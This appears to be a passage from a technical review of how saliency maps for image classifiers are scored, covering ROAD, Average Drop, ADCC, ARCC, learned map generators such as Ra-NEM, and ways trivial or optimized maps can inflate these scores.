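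As in that test, the new network may use different pixels from the original one. If the original recognizes a bird by its beak, for example, the new network can learn to use the feet once the beak is gone, and a correct map then counts as a failure. The fill can also be a problem, because the new network can identify a bird from a black hole in its shape.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with a blend of its surroundings plus a little noise, so that the altered image looks more natural. Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. The ROAD score is the average difference in confidence between the two orders. If the confidence is 0.8 without the least important pixels and 0.1 without the most important ones, the difference is 0.7.

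Filling each removed pixel with the average of its neighbors probably reduces the advantage of scattered maps. If we remove the middle pixel from a row with the values 4, 5 and 6, the fill restores it exactly. Removing the pixels that a scattered map highlights therefore loses little from the smooth parts of an image, while removing those that a compact map highlights loses a whole region that the fill can't reconstruct. In fine stripes, though, removing even a single pixel can destroy real detail, because the fill turns a row of 0, 1, 0 into 0, 0, 0.

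ROAD, like insertion and deletion, uses only how a map ranks the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and leaves 1 unchanged. This made a map with a few bright areas bright almost everywhere, but its ROAD score stayed at 0.71.

### Trivial maps that score well

Average Drop does depend on the values, but a map of all ones gets the best possible score. Multiplying the photograph by it changes nothing, so the confidence doesn't fall. ADCC, the composite score from JAFAR's test, was meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of its three parts:

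ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop))

Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image. Complexity is the map's average value, so a map of all ones has a complexity of 1 and an ADCC of zero.

Domeniconi and colleagues got around this with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. This only dims the photograph, which the network can usually still recognize. If the drop is 10% and the two odd pixels always stay in the same place, the coherency is 1 and

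ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

A map that contains no information about the network or the photograph scored 73.3 out of 100, the same as JAFAR. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real CAM-type methods.

In Schinagl and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, Average Drop was 84% for Grad-CAM but only 23% for integrated gradients. The lower figure may be an accident of how the maps were rescaled. If software rescales a map from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, every pixel with no attribution gets 0.5, and the masked image is a dimmed copy of the whole photograph.

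Domeniconi and colleagues proposed ARCC, which replaces the drop term with ROAD, and also used it to test RefineCAM. Almost all the pixels in the trivial map are tied, so removing the "most important" ones does about as much harm as removing the "least important". If the ROAD score is 0.05, ARCC falls to 3/(1 + 2 + 20) = 0.13. All the trivial maps in the test scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

### Shapes on busy backgrounds

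To find out which score is most reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues made images for which they had good reason to believe they knew the correct map. Each image contains a filled or empty circle, square or triangle with a random color, size, angle and position. The backgrounds come from the crowded drawings in the *Where's Waldo?* books, and all six classes share the same set, so the background doesn't help identify the class. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, even though those images had different backgrounds from the training images.

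A network that relied on these varied backgrounds would make mistakes in training, unlike one that relied on the constant patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Even so, the shape is not exactly the correct map. A single corner can be enough to tell a square from a circle, and to recognize that a circle is empty, the network has to respond to the background inside the line.

The researchers compared the maps from ten methods with the shapes and checked how well each score correlated with this comparison. ARCC had the highest correlation. They repeated the test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, where ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average Drop had the lowest correlation in both tests.

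These results are strong evidence against relying on Average Drop, but weaker evidence for preferring ARCC to ROAD. Many of the shapes are very small, and ARCC includes a term that favors small maps, which would partly explain its high correlation. The same term lowers the score of an accurate map when a network really does use a large area. A map that covers 60% of a landscape, with perfect coherency and a perfect ROAD score, gets an ARCC of only 3/(1 + 1/0.4 + 1) = 0.67. The tests also took all CAM-type maps from the shallowest stage of each network, so they don't show how well ARCC works on the usual coarse maps.

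### Training maps to maximize the scores

If insertion and deletion measured faithfulness perfectly, the best method would be to optimize them directly. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce the map:

1. The second network ranks all the pixels, based on the classifier's internal responses to the image.
2. A random number k determines how many of the highest-ranked pixels stay visible. Black, blur or noise replaces the rest.
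3. Training adjusts the second network so that the classifier keeps its original prediction. The classifier itself doesn't change.

Because k varies, training raises the whole insertion curve and not just one point on it. A finished map takes 0.004 seconds. The table shows insertion minus deletion:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
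| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth of nine on VGG16. The researchers think this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in one pass, without checking it against the classifier's output, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area.

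A high score here mainly shows that the training worked. Muzellec and colleagues had suggested that methods such as occlusion have a milder version of the same problem, scoring well because they alter images in much the same way as the tests do. Møller and colleagues reply that they trained with several fills and random values of k, so Ra-NEM can't have adapted to one test. Its maps were also stable under noise and changed when the classifier's weights did. These checks rule out some ways to get a misleadingly high score, but a map can pass them and still highlight the wrong pixels.

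The fill still affects how the methods rank. On ConvNeXt, integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253 with the usual combination of black for deletion and blur for insertion. With the same fill for deletion and insertion, RISE scored higher than integrated gradients, whether that fill was noise, black or blur. Ra-NEM scored highest in every case.

Zhang and McMillan show that directly optimizing a fidelity score can produce poor explanations. They adjusted a separate set of masks for each image to maximize insertion alone. On ResNet-50 this gave an insertion score of 0.849, far above Grad-CAM's 0.563, but the maps were fragmented and had the worst deletion score of any method. When they ran the optimization on an all-black image, the masks created patterns that led the network to predict the requested class for 97.1% of the targets.

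They also tested whether the altered images produced the prediction in the same way as the original photograph. For each photograph, they switched off the feature maps that most supported the prediction until its probability halved, then reran the insertion test. Grad-CAM kept 43% of its score and the optimized maps kept 82%, so the optimized maps mostly relied on other features.

Limiting how far the optimization could push the network's internal responses from their original values removed most of the artifacts, but also most of the gain over Grad-CAM. One version had an insertion score of 0.590, kept 42% of that score, and produced the requested class from a black image only 0.1% of the time.

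Ra-NEM is less able to exploit the network because it learns one rule for all images and uses several fills. But nobody has reported the black-image test for it, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from exploiting the network.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimizing single pixels could exploit high-frequency artifacts, so their method ranks square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide during training. Its maps still follow object outlines closely, but much of that finer detail probably comes from DINOv3, the pretrained network they use to produce the maps, rather than from the classifier.

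### Consequences for the remedies

A remedy can raise a score through a side effect, without describing the network any better. For each kind of remedy, some results are therefore more convincing than others:

| Remedy | Gain that may be a side effect | More convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging or filtering gradients | Higher insertion, because smooth maps reveal connected areas | Deletion improves as well |
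| Spreading each cell over a wider area | Lower Average Drop, because more of the photograph stays visible | Average Drop improves with the same area visible |
| Multiplying maps from several layers | Higher ADCC or ARCC, because the map's total shrinks | ROAD improves, since it ignores the total |
| Learned upsampling | More of the map on the object, because the upsampler follows edges in the photograph | Maps differ correctly for two classifiers trained to use different things |

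None of the common scores is a good test of fine detail. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier scores in general, but its own insertion and deletion tests have the same weakness. They alter 1.8% of the pixels at a time, or about 900 pixels in a 224×224 image, and the order within each group doesn't affect the result. A cat's whisker 1 pixel wide and 40 pixels long makes up less than 5% of a group, so a map that puts it slightly in the wrong place would get almost the same score. The paper proposes an additional score based on how few pixels a map highlights, but a map can highlight few pixels and still highlight the wrong ones.

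A better test would alter only the detail in question. For example, to check whether a network uses a cat's stripes, one could blur the stripes that the map highlights, blur an equal number of pixels in nearby stripes that it does not highlight, and compare the changes in the class score. Both sets would have the same size, shape and fill, so the side effects of blurring would largely cancel out.
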